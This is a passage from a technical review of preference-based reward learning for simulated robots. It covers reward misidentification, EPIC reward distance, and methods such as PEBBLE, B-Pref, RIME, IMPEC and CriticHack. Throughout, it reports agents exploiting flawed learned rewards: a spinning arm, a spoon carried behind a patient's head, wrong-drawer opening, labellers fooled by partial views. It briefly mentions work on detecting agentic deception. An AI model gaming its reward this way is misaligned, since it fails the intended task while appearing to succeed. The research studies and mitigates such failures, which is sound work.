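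Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. They show that the ambiguity disappears if the labeller's beliefs about the clips are varied enough, even if some are wrong. In one of their examples, a person rates pieces of code and overlooks a security hole. If no other piece has a hole, the ratings contain no information about how bad security holes are, and the learned reward might even favour them. Adding one piece in which the person notices a hole solves the problem, if the researchers know which holes the person noticed. In the robot's case, labellers have to recognise some failed grasps, and someone has to know which ones fooled them.

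Anyone checking the labellers' judgements needs a better view than the labellers have. If there are only a few clips to check, it might be simpler to show every labeller that better view, which is roughly what the white lines did. A model of the labeller's beliefs would be more useful if it could predict mistakes in clips that nobody has checked. Lang and Forré suggest building one from large pretrained networks. One network would represent what happened, and a second, perhaps an earlier and less capable version of the first, would represent what a person would notice. They call the idea preliminary and had not tested it.

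In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that beliefs specified by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks, and train a second model to look for deception in the full record of what the agent did. Lang and colleagues mention the less ambitious option of combining many cheap labels based on a partial view with a smaller number of expensive ones based on a full view. In the grasping task, for instance, labellers could check some clips from a second camera angle.

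## Why can an accurate reward model still produce bad behaviour?

A policy trained on a learned reward can perform badly under the true reward even when every label is correct and the reward model predicts test labels almost perfectly. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification.

A reward model's inputs can be divided into causal features, which affect the true reward, and nuisance features, which do not. If a robot arm has to touch a target, the distance to the target is causal and the speed of the joints is almost entirely a nuisance. The two can still be correlated in the data, for instance because a skilled policy produces both short distances and fast movements. A label records which run is better but not why, so the reward model can fit the labels by relying on either feature. Relying on the nuisance is the standard case of causal confusion. A model can also use a causal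 feature in the wrong way, or fail to capture that a feature matters only in some situations.

Checking the model on new data, the usual protection against overfitting, doesn't help much here because the test runs come from the same source as the training runs. They contain the same correlations, so a model that relies on those correlations passes the test.

### Telling a bad reward from bad training

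If an agent does badly, the learned reward may be wrong, or the reinforcement learning may have failed to maximise it. Tien and colleagues tell these cases apart by training a second policy on the true reward and computing the learned reward of both policies. If the bad policy gets more learned reward than the good one, the reinforcement learning worked and the learned reward is wrong. If the good policy gets more, the reinforcement learning failed to find behaviour with a higher learned reward.

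The main experiment used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a spot on a person's arm. The researchers took an expert policy and replaced 0% to 100% of its actions with random ones, in steps of 20%, to get 324 runs of varying quality. They labelled every possible pair of runs by true reward, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and tested the reward models on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. Each policy then trained for a million steps, and the results are averages over three seeds.

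| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward | Learned reward of the two policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 277 and 124 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 | 16.6 and 10.3 |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the good policy did, so poor policy training can't explain the failures.

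The data set is more limited than its 52,326 labels suggest, because they all compare the same 324 runs. Comparing every pair gives a full ranking of those runs but adds no new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues' 700 labels for a robotics task covered up to 1,400 different clips, though much shorter ones. Many of the 52,326 labels are also easy to predict. If the runs were spread evenly over the six levels of randomness, about five in six pairs compare runs from different levels, and a model could predict most of those labels from how erratic the movements are.

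### A spinning arm and a spoon behind the head

In Reacher, the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it very fast. The reward model correctly gave a lower score to a run in which the arm just folds than to one in which it reaches the target. But states with a high true reward in the training data also had slightly higher joint speeds, and the model had learned a small bonus for speed.

A small bonus for speed is harmless while speeds are low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model adds 0.1 per step for each unit of speed, and speeds in the training data stay below 5. The error is then under 0.5 per step, so it rarely changes which of two runs scores higher. At a speed of 100, the bonus is 10 per step, more than the arm could gain by touching the target. Tien and colleagues found that joint speed varied enormously over the spinning runs.

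The Feeding error involved a causal feature. The true reward depends on how far the spoon is from the mouth, whichever side it is on. Nearly all the runs approached from the front, and the reward model learned to use the signed difference in position instead, which becomes negative behind the mouth. Leaving out everything else that affects the reward, the two compare as follows:

| Position of the spoon | True reward (minus the distance) | Learned reward (minus the signed difference) |
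| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The columns agree everywhere in front of the mouth. Only a comparison that includes a position behind the mouth, such as 5 cm behind against 2 cm in front, can expose the error. If 2% of the test pairs are like this and the model gets all of them wrong, its accuracy is still 98%. This reward encourages a policy to carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The robot learned to do so, though it still fed the patient in 60% of runs.

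The Itch Scratching robot made the same mistake about distance. Its reward model also gave too much weight to the movement of two joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

Tien and colleagues diagnosed these errors with saliency maps, which show how much the learned reward would change if each input increased slightly. For a correct Feeding reward, the effect of moving the spoon further back should flip from positive to negative as the spoon passes the mouth, but in the learned reward it hardly changed. This check can be done without the true reward, but only by someone who knows what the map should look like, which is easier for the position of a spoon than for the pixels of an Atari screen.

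### What made the problem worse

Distractor features had the clearest effect in Reacher, where eight of the 13 inputs, including the joint angles and speeds, play no direct part in the true reward. The policy improved almost linearly as the researchers removed more of these features. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the main error there concerned the position of the spoon, which a reward model for that task needs.

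Labelling errors did disproportionate damage. One simulated teacher mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, mostly ones with nearly equal runs. The policy was far worse than with error-free labels, but the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high. Adding more labels with the same error rate seems to have made the policy even worse. Another teacher skipped any pair in which both runs were bad. Its labels were all correct, but the policy was still worse, so gaps in the data can do similar harm. Validation accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality across these experiments. Some reward models at 99.5% led to worse policies than models at 98.5% that had learned from fewer labels.

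Using a larger reward model did not reliably fix the problem. Performance rose steadily with model size only in Feeding with the largest data set. In Reacher with the same amount of data, performance rose at first as the network grew, then fell below that of the smallest network.

Hiding causal features was the most damaging change in Feeding. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled its contents on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe everything. The main experiment had a success rate of only 60% even though the reward model could observe all the causal features, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some other way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the reward model needed this information to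 learn the task even though the policy did not need it to perform the task.

Preference learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even with no distractors, label errors or hidden information, and with a larger network and more data. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had all the measurements needed to detect a scratch but did not learn how to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. They suspect that simple correlations that hold throughout a run are easier to learn than a rule in which each measurement matters only when several others have the right values.

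### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers who know the true reward can also compare it with the learned one directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because two rewards can look very different and still have the same best policies. One may be a multiple of the other, or it may add a bonus for progress and an equal penalty for going back, which cancel out. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which ignores such differences.

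Its first stage removes balanced bonuses. Let *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) be the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s*′, and let γ be the discount factor. Let *M*(*s*) be the average reward for leaving state *s* when the action and the next state are both random, and let *m* be the average of *M* over random states. EPIC replaces the original reward with

$$R_{\text{adjusted}} = R(s,a,s') + \gamma M(s') - M(s) - \gamma m$$

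A balanced bonus makes a state more attractive to enter and equally less attractive to leave, so its effects cancel. The last term removes any constant.

The next stage computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over some collection of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones 0.71 and exactly opposite ones 1.

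The answer depends on where one looks. Take the spoon again, leave out the first stage for simplicity, and compare the true and the learned reward at five evenly spaced positions:

| Positions compared | Correlation | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 40 cm in front to the mouth | 1 | 0 |
| From 20 cm in front to 20 cm behind | 0 | 0.71 |
| From the mouth to 40 cm behind | −1 | 1 |

The learned reward is the same in every row. It looks perfect on the training data but is as wrong as possible on the behaviour of a policy that has moved behind the head.

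Tien and colleagues found the same pattern, in a milder form, when they measured distances from the true reward.

| Reward model | Distance on the training data | Distance on the policy's behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels with some errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

On the training data, the model trained on faulty labels was closer to the true reward, by EPIC distance, than the one trained on correct labels, but on the policy's behaviour it was further away. The same was true of the larger network compared with the smaller one. A more flexible model can fit the true reward more closely where there is data, but that doesn't determine its output elsewhere. Hidden features were an exception. The Feeding model that could not observe the food was far from the true reward even on the training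 data (0.684, against 0.165 for the model that could), so measuring EPIC distance would have revealed the problem before any policy was trained.

Gleave and colleagues prove a guarantee that makes the role of coverage explicit. If an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward, the amount of true reward it loses is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

Here ‖*R*‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward, and *K* is the largest factor by which any transition is more frequent under the best policy for either reward than under the coverage distribution. In the earlier example of distribution shift, one situation made up 0.1% of the labelled behaviour but half of the policy's time, so *K* is at least 500. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of around 1, the bound is then 800,000 times *D*. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the agent can't lose more than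 about 200 in total, so the bound is informative only if *D* is below 0.00025.

The researchers also designed a reward to defeat their own distance measure. In the task, an agent has to steer a point around a wall to a goal. The "Mirage" reward is identical to the true one except near a spot on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. On random movements, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preferences. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, against −5.6 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true reward. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 when the researchers measured it on a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which sometimes got around the wall and then strayed from the goal.

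EPIC's first stage combines states and actions at random, including combinations that can't occur. If one of the rewards is a neural network, its outputs for those combinations may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes an alternative for this reason, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with data that cover few of the possible transitions. None of these measures can replace a test with an actual policy when the true reward is unknown.

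### When more data helped

The Half-Cheetah runner is the exception among Tien and colleagues' tasks. The learned reward was misidentified with few labels, but with more labels it scored the good policy higher.

| Number of labels | Learned reward of the policy trained on it | Learned reward of the good policy | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 0.40 |
| 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 0.65 |
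| 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 0.33 |

The policy trained on the true reward succeeded 86% of the time. The largest data set, with 52,326 labels, produced the best of the three reward models but the worst of the three policies, so someone who judged the reward models only by success rate would have rejected the best one. Tien and colleagues attribute this policy's low success rate to reinforcement learning and expect more careful tuning to fix it. That is plausible, but they don't report trying it.

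They think more data worked here because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model observes directly. In Feeding, more data also raised the success rate, from 0.06 to 0.44 and then 0.60, but the reward model still scored the worse policy higher. In Reacher, the success rate never got above 0.10. More labels can help, but this seems to depend on whether the additional runs break the misleading correlation, and runs from the same source may not.

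### Choosing comparisons that break the correlation

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks around misleading correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In most of the good runs the agent walks to the goal and stops, so calm water predicts success, but a policy can also calm the water by standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, a feature such as the colour of a key or the position of a door identifies the goal 90% of the time in training but no longer indicates it in the test.

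"Offline" means that all the runs exist before learning starts and the program can only choose which of them to compare. The researchers limited low-scoring runs to 10% of the data, reasoning that serious failures are damaging in the real world and would be rare in real data. This limit makes the problem harder, since the runs in which the agent stops in the wrong place are the ones that could correct the error.

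Their remedy, IMPEC, builds a ranking of runs instead of a set of unrelated pairs. Its reward model keeps a probability distribution over its weights. At each step, the program

1. picks the run whose place in the ranking would reveal most about the weights,
2. asks for comparisons until it has found that place,
3. derives a preference between the new run and every other run in the ranking, and
4. trains the reward model on all the preferences so far.

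Sorting 30 runs this way takes at most 119 comparisons and gives 435 ordered pairs if there are no ties. A rare run in which the agent stops in the wrong place is then paired with every better run in the ranking, whereas an ordinary label would pair it with only one.

Each method could use 300 questions on the simpler tasks and 600 on Lava Position and Go to Door. The table gives the average true return over five seeds.

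| Task | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava Position | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

Each run tends either to learn the goal or to follow the misleading feature, which the averages obscure. In a separate test with 25 seeds, the ordinary method failed six times and IMPEC twice (p = 0.08). The results consistently favour IMPEC, but most of the evidence is weak, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing informative pairs without building a ranking also failed six times out of 25, so selection alone apparently did not reduce failures.

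They report that the ordinary method needs ten times as much data as IMPEC to become as reliable. This compares the ordinary method's 1,500 labelled pairs with the 150 that IMPEC started from, but IMPEC also asked the labeller another 150 questions to sort its ranking. If those are included, the ordinary method needs five times as many answers. The labels also contained few errors. One wrong answer can put a run in the wrong place in IMPEC's ranking, and every preference derived from that place may then be wrong too.

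### Asking for reasons

If a misleading feature appears with the right one in every run, no choice of comparisons can separate them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a simulated robot arm that has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. An ordinary reward model predicted 98% of new labels correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so that model was systematically following colour.

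Their method adds a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A fixed language model converts the reason into a vector *ψ*, and the reward model converts each run into a vector *φ* of the same length. The part of the run that lies in the direction of the reason is

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi$$

Training requires this part of the vector to account for the preference. In the version that worked best on the cubes, it also pushes the rest of the vector to contribute the same reward to both runs, so colour can explain the label only if it becomes part of the direction that represents size. Training on several tasks at once helps prevent this, because the larger cube is red in some tasks and blue in others.

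Training on two tasks without reasons raised accuracy on the swapped colours from 54% to 60%, and adding reasons raised it to 82%. With images and four tasks, accuracy was 53% without reasons and 96% with them. The ordinary method improved only slightly as the number of labels per task grew from 200 to 2,000, as one would expect if the extra labels repeat the same correlation. Accuracy reached 78% when only a quarter of the labels came with reasons.

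The reasons were always correct and named the one feature that mattered. Real labellers may not manage this, because a person who dislikes how a robot moves can't always say why. Two related methods get the missing information in other ways. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets people move objects while the robot's motion stays the same, so that only the moved object can explain the correction. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses language to make a reward learned from demonstrations insensitive to irrelevant measurements.

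### High accuracy from easy comparisons

A reward model can be accurate overall but still miss one specific kind of failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a large frozen model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but when the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

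The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure. Wrong-drawer runs made up about 17% of the failures before training. In the rest, the robot mostly achieved little, and Robometer must have ranked these correctly about 91% of the time to reach the overall score:

$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own signal for a completed task raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6. A physical robot running the policies opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before training on Robometer and 24% after.

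This falls outside Tien and colleagues' definition because the policy also got better at the task, which would make the problem harder to notice. Luo and colleagues explain that mild optimisation makes a type of behaviour more common if its average reward is higher than that of the behaviour it can replace. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, so both successes and wrong-drawer runs became more common at the expense of the runs that achieved little. Training can therefore make a wrong behaviour more common even when the reward model scores it below the right one, as long as it scores above more obvious failures.

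The rule needs only the initial policy's runs, so it can predict the problem before training. It was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction in advance. They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each run, a program moves every object the instruction doesn't mention back to its original place, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward, and wrong-drawer runs rose by only 1.9 points.

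Accuracy is still useful. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) used three simulated manipulation tasks to compare reward models at different stages of training, and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on new runs and the performance of the resulting policies. The models ranged from an untuned general-purpose one to fully trained ones, and they predicted progress scores from 1 to 5 instead of preferences. Tien and colleagues, by contrast, mostly compared models that were already above 90% accuracy. Accuracy is probably better for telling poor reward models from decent ones than for ranking the decent ones. But even the finished RoboReward model did badly on Luo and colleagues' drawer task, where training a policy with it raised the rate of wrong-drawer runs by 11.6 points.

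### What synthetic labels and offline data leave untested

Programs supplied the preference labels in the experiments by Tien, Chen and Hwang and their colleagues. Human labels would have the same basic problem, since a person who knows exactly why one run is better still can't express it in a label that only names the winner. But the experiments can't show how human errors would interact with misleading features, because simulated errors are unrelated to features like the colour of a cube or the smoothness of a movement. If people tend to prefer smooth movements whether or not the robot succeeds, smoothness would predict their labels even in data where it is unrelated to success.

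A human-labelled dataset would probably also be much smaller. In 2017, contractors took three to five seconds per pair of short clips. At that rate, 52,326 labels would take between 44 and 73 hours, and whole runs take longer to watch.

When every run is collected in advance, the results don't show whether labels on the policy's own behaviour would have corrected the errors. One label on a run where the spoon is behind the patient's head provides information that thousands of labels on normal feeding do not. However, a preliminary experiment by Tien and colleagues with fifty rounds of new labels suggests that labelling the policy's own behaviour isn't always enough.

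Policies trained entirely offline raise a different difficulty because they can do well with a worthless reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that such policies often perform well on standard data sets even when all the rewards are zero or have the wrong sign. Offline algorithms avoid behaviour that the data don't cover, so if the data contain mostly sensible behaviour, the policy will be sensible too. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) likewise found that many standard tasks barely need a reward, though navigation to random goals does. Good performance on a task that barely needs a reward reveals little about the reward model. By staying close to the data, the policy also avoids the situations in which a misidentified reward would do harm.

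Tien et al. and Chen et al. avoided this difficulty by letting their policies act freely in the simulator. Hwang et al. trained theirs offline on data of mixed quality. Their policies did better than ones that only imitated the data, so the learned reward must have contributed something. But their policies could not find the reward's remaining errors by trial and error, as happened with the spinning arm.

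## Can a sound reward model be learned from few or faulty labels?

Human labels are slow to collect, and some of them are wrong. In a series of papers since 2021, researchers have tried to train simulated robots with fewer labels and, later, with worse ones. Nearly all of these papers evaluate a method by how well the agent performs for a given number of labels. That measure doesn't show whether the reward model would also work for a new agent.

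### PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, reworked the 2017 method so that the agent could reuse its past experience, and most later methods build on the result. Training goes through these steps:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without any labels, earning a reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
2. The program picks pairs of clips and sends them to the labeller.
3. It fits three reward models to all the labels so far, with the same loss as in 2017.
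4. It recalculates the reward of every step in the agent's memory.
5. The agent trains on this memory and adds new experience to it. On the walking and running tasks, the program goes back to step 2 every 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes.

The exploration reward for a state *s* is

$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where *s*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the *k*-th nearest state in the agent's memory. A state far from everything in memory earns more. Maximising this reward roughly maximises the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its time over them. An untrained robot moves at random, so a labeller has little to go on when comparing two of its clips. After exploration, the clips show more varied and coherent movements.

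PEBBLE chooses pairs by drawing a large batch and keeping those whose predicted preference is closest to 50:50. The 2017 rule kept pairs on which the three networks disagreed. If all three networks gave each clip a 0.5 chance of being preferred, PEBBLE would select the pair but the 2017 rule would not.

The agent learns with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, meaning that it can learn from experience gathered by earlier versions of the policy. The policy gradient methods of 2017 use fresh experience and then discard it. Reusing old experience saves practice, but it causes a problem when the reward model keeps changing. SAC trains a network, the Q-function, to predict how much reward will follow an action. For each stored step, the training target is roughly

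$$\text{stored reward} + \gamma \times \text{predicted value of the next state}$$

Suppose an early reward model gave a robot a reward of 0.8 for leaning forward, and new labels then lowered it to 0.1. If 90% of the stored examples still have the old reward, the average is 0.73, so the agent keeps leaning forward long after the labels corrected the error. Each training target also includes the predicted value of the next state, so the outdated reward spreads to the steps that lead up to it. Relabelling every stored example with the updated reward model removes the conflict between old and new rewards at once.

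Ibarz and colleagues had already solved this problem in 2018 by recomputing rewards for each batch. PEBBLE added exploration before the first label and tested how much relabelling and exploration each mattered. On Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, relabelling improved performance considerably with 1,400 labels, and exploration improved it further. Lee and colleagues published this comparison as curves averaged over ten runs, without numerical scores.

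The PEBBLE paper compared PEBBLE with its own version of the 2017 method on three tasks, Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, using labels from a synthetic oracle. PEBBLE got 400, 700 or 1,400 labels, and the older method got 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. The older method, which used a policy gradient algorithm called PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 labels. Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase improved the older method on Walker and Quadruped, so some of its disadvantage came from a lack of exploration.

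PEBBLE needed far more labels on some of the robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, another benchmark. The budgets there ranged from 2,500 to 50,000 labels.

### The one-legged walker

The *PEBBLE* paper also reports that human feedback can prevent reward exploitation, but the reward exploited in its example was hand-written. An agent trained on the benchmark's formula for walking got the maximum score while using only one leg. The researchers labelled 200 pairs of clips, and an agent trained on those labels walked more naturally, using both legs.

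This example shows that people can correct behaviour that a reward formula fails to penalise. An oracle based on the same formula could not have fixed the gait, because a one-legged walk earns full points. For the same reason, the benchmark scores on Walker don't show how the agents walked. However, the labellers knew what they wanted to correct, and the example doesn't show that the learned reward had no loopholes of its own.

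The researchers also taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 labels, compared with about 900 in 2017.

### Teachers that make mistakes

To see how methods cope with less reliable answers, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, published a benchmark with simulated teachers that have human-like faults. The teacher first checks whether to skip the pair or call it a tie. Otherwise it prefers clip 1 with probability

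$$P_1 = \frac{e^{\beta S_1}}{e^{\beta S_1} + e^{\beta S_2}}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_{i,t}$$

Here *r* is the true reward, *H* is the length of the clip, *β* sets how consistent the teacher is, and *γ* sets how short-sighted it is. The teacher's answer then flips with probability *ε*. Each teacher in the benchmark has only one fault.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
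| Oracle | *β* infinite, *γ* = 1, *ε* = 0 | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stochastic | *β* = 1 | Often errs on close pairs, rarely on clear ones |
| Mistake | *ε* = 0.1 | Gets 10% of pairs wrong, however clear they are |
| Myopic | *γ* = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |
| Skip | Minimum total | Discards a pair if neither clip earns enough |
| Equal | Minimum gap | Calls a tie if the totals are close |

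The myopic setting is fairly severe, giving the last ten steps of a 50-step clip 65% of the weight and the first step almost none. The thresholds for skipping and ties are a tenth of what an average clip currently earns, so they rise as the agent improves. If an agent earns 800 points in a 1,000-step episode, an average 50-step clip earns 40. The teacher then skips a pair if neither clip reaches 4 points, or calls a tie if the two are less than 4 points apart.

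The stochastic teacher and the mistake teacher produce different kinds of error. With *β* = 1, the stochastic teacher is wrong 38% of the time when the gap is 0.5 points and less than 1% of the time when it is 5 points. The mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time at either gap. *Residual Reward Models* points out that the mistake teacher's errors produce labels that no reward function can explain. PEBBLE's query selection may also raise the stochastic teacher's error rate, since it favours pairs that look close.

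Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the 2017 method on four tasks. They divided each agent's average return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and published these ratios only in charts. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle and with teachers that skip pairs or call ties, but often did badly when labels could be wrong. On Quadruped, skipping and ties even gave better results than the oracle's perfect labels. This is plausible because the oracle always picks a winner, which forces the reward model to fit differences that hardly matter.

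*RIME* repeats some of these tests and reports PEBBLE's scores. It measures Walker and Quadruped in points and the two robot-arm tasks by success rate.

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistake, 30% | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

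The differences among the first four rows are mostly within the variation between runs. Getting 30% of labels wrong clearly hurts performance, even with two to four times as many labels as at low error rates. With 10% wrong, PEBBLE scored 749 on Walker and succeeded 93% of the time on Button Press. These two results suggest a moderate loss, although *RIME* cites B-Pref for the claim that 10% wrong labels can "dramatically degrade" performance.

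*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses B-Pref's teachers, adapting them to a labeller who approves or rejects one clip at a time.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge was so sensitive

Ibarz and colleagues ran their mislabelling tests on Atari with the same setup as their human experiments, including expert recordings and 6,800 labels. They don't explain why an error rate of 5 to 10% did so much damage in Montezuma's Revenge when it hardly mattered in most games, but a likely reason is that points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge. If nine out of ten pairs contain no points in either clip and should be ties, only 680 of the 6,800 labels have a real winner. If the labeller also makes mistakes on 10% of all pairs, and a mistake on a tie means naming a winner at random, there are 612 invented preferences and 612 correct ones. The invented preferences are random, so they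 would cancel out with enough data, but a neural network can memorise a few hundred of them. In a game with frequent points, correct labels on similar clips would outnumber most mistakes.

The harm from labeling mistakes doesn't depend only on how common they are. Most of the robot benchmarks give reward at nearly every step, so their results probably understate the problem for tasks with rare rewards.

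### Training on the model's own answers

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds two techniques to PEBBLE to get more out of each correct label. In pseudo-labelling, the reward model predicts the preferred clip in unlabelled pairs, and a prediction becomes a training label if the model is at least 99% or 99.9% confident, depending on the task. Cropping cuts a slightly shorter piece out of each clip in a labelled pair and assumes that the preference stays the same.

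On Window Open, a Meta-World task, SURF used 400 labels to match SAC trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE had needed 2,500. SURF also worked on camera images in Walker, where 200 labels were enough to come close to the results of training on the true reward. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues had tried a different way of learning from unlabelled Atari frames, but it brought little benefit and made training less stable.

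Park and colleagues tested SURF only with error-free labels from an oracle. *RIME* tested it with label error rates of up to 30%, and SURF averaged 211 points on Walker, compared with 692 for plain PEBBLE. This gap would be expected if SURF's pseudo-labels copy the errors of a reward model trained on faulty labels.

Pseudo-labels could also strengthen a loophole. If the reward model is 99.9% confident that a near miss beats standing still, every such pair adds another label favouring the near miss. Cropping poses a similar risk when rewards are rare. If an agent picks up a key in the last few steps of a clip, a crop can cut out the pickup but keep the label, which teaches the model to reward the approach. Park and colleagues tested SURF on tasks with frequent rewards, where cutting off a few steps seldom changes which clip is better.

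### Filtering out suspicious labels

RIME is designed for wrong labels. It relies on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that strongly contradicts the current reward model is more likely to be a mistake. For a label that names a winner, the contradiction is measured by −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to that winner. RIME keeps the label if this value is below

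$$-\log\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho + \beta_t\, s$$

Here *ρ* is the largest loss among the labels trusted in the last update, and *s* is the standard deviation of the contradiction across labels. The factor *βₜ* falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter becomes stricter. With *ρ* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.5, it initially rejects labels the model gave less than a 2% chance, and later those given less than 6%. RIME also reverses any label the model gave less than a 0.1% chance.

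A reward model with random weights would be poor at separating correct labels from wrong ones, so RIME first trains it to predict the exploration reward. With 30% of labels wrong, RIME scored 741 on Walker, where PEBBLE scored 431. On Button Press, RIME succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 22% for PEBBLE. With 500 labels instead of 1,000, RIME's score on Walker was only 493.

The researchers also tested RIME with five students who had no background in robotics. The students labelled 100 pairs of clips to teach Hopper to backflip, and it learned to do several in a row. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with the reward formula that OpenAI researchers wrote by hand in 2017. The paper treats these disagreements as errors, but the formula had produced a less elegant backflip than human labels had, so the students may sometimes have been right. The real errors were probably also concentrated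 in pairs whose clips were about equally good. If 40 of the 100 labels were wrong at random, there would be only 20 more correct labels than wrong ones, which is very little for learning a backflip.

### Smoothing and conservative estimates

A simpler defence is to soften the labels by training the reward model to predict a 95% chance, rather than certainty, that the preferred clip wins. The loss is then lowest when the preferred clip's predicted total reward exceeds the other's by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows. B-Pref tested this on Walker with 10% of labels wrong and found only a marginal gain. RIME tested the same formula with 30% wrong, and it helped on only one of four tasks, and then only slightly.

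The 2017 correction for random answers softens the model's prediction instead of the label. If the model's total predicted rewards for two clips differ by 10 and the label contradicts them, the comparison adds 9.5 to the loss with a softened label, but only about 3 with the 2017 correction. The poor results for softened labels therefore aren't evidence against that correction.

Softened labels work better when labels are scarce than when they are wrong. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses them to stop the reward model from becoming overconfident. It also states that an agent can exploit a reward model fitted to scarce labels, and that this exploitation makes the Q-function overestimate the value of the agent's actions. STAR therefore trains a second, more cautious Q-function that uses only actions in the agent's memory, and penalises the policy for departing from what this function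 recommends.

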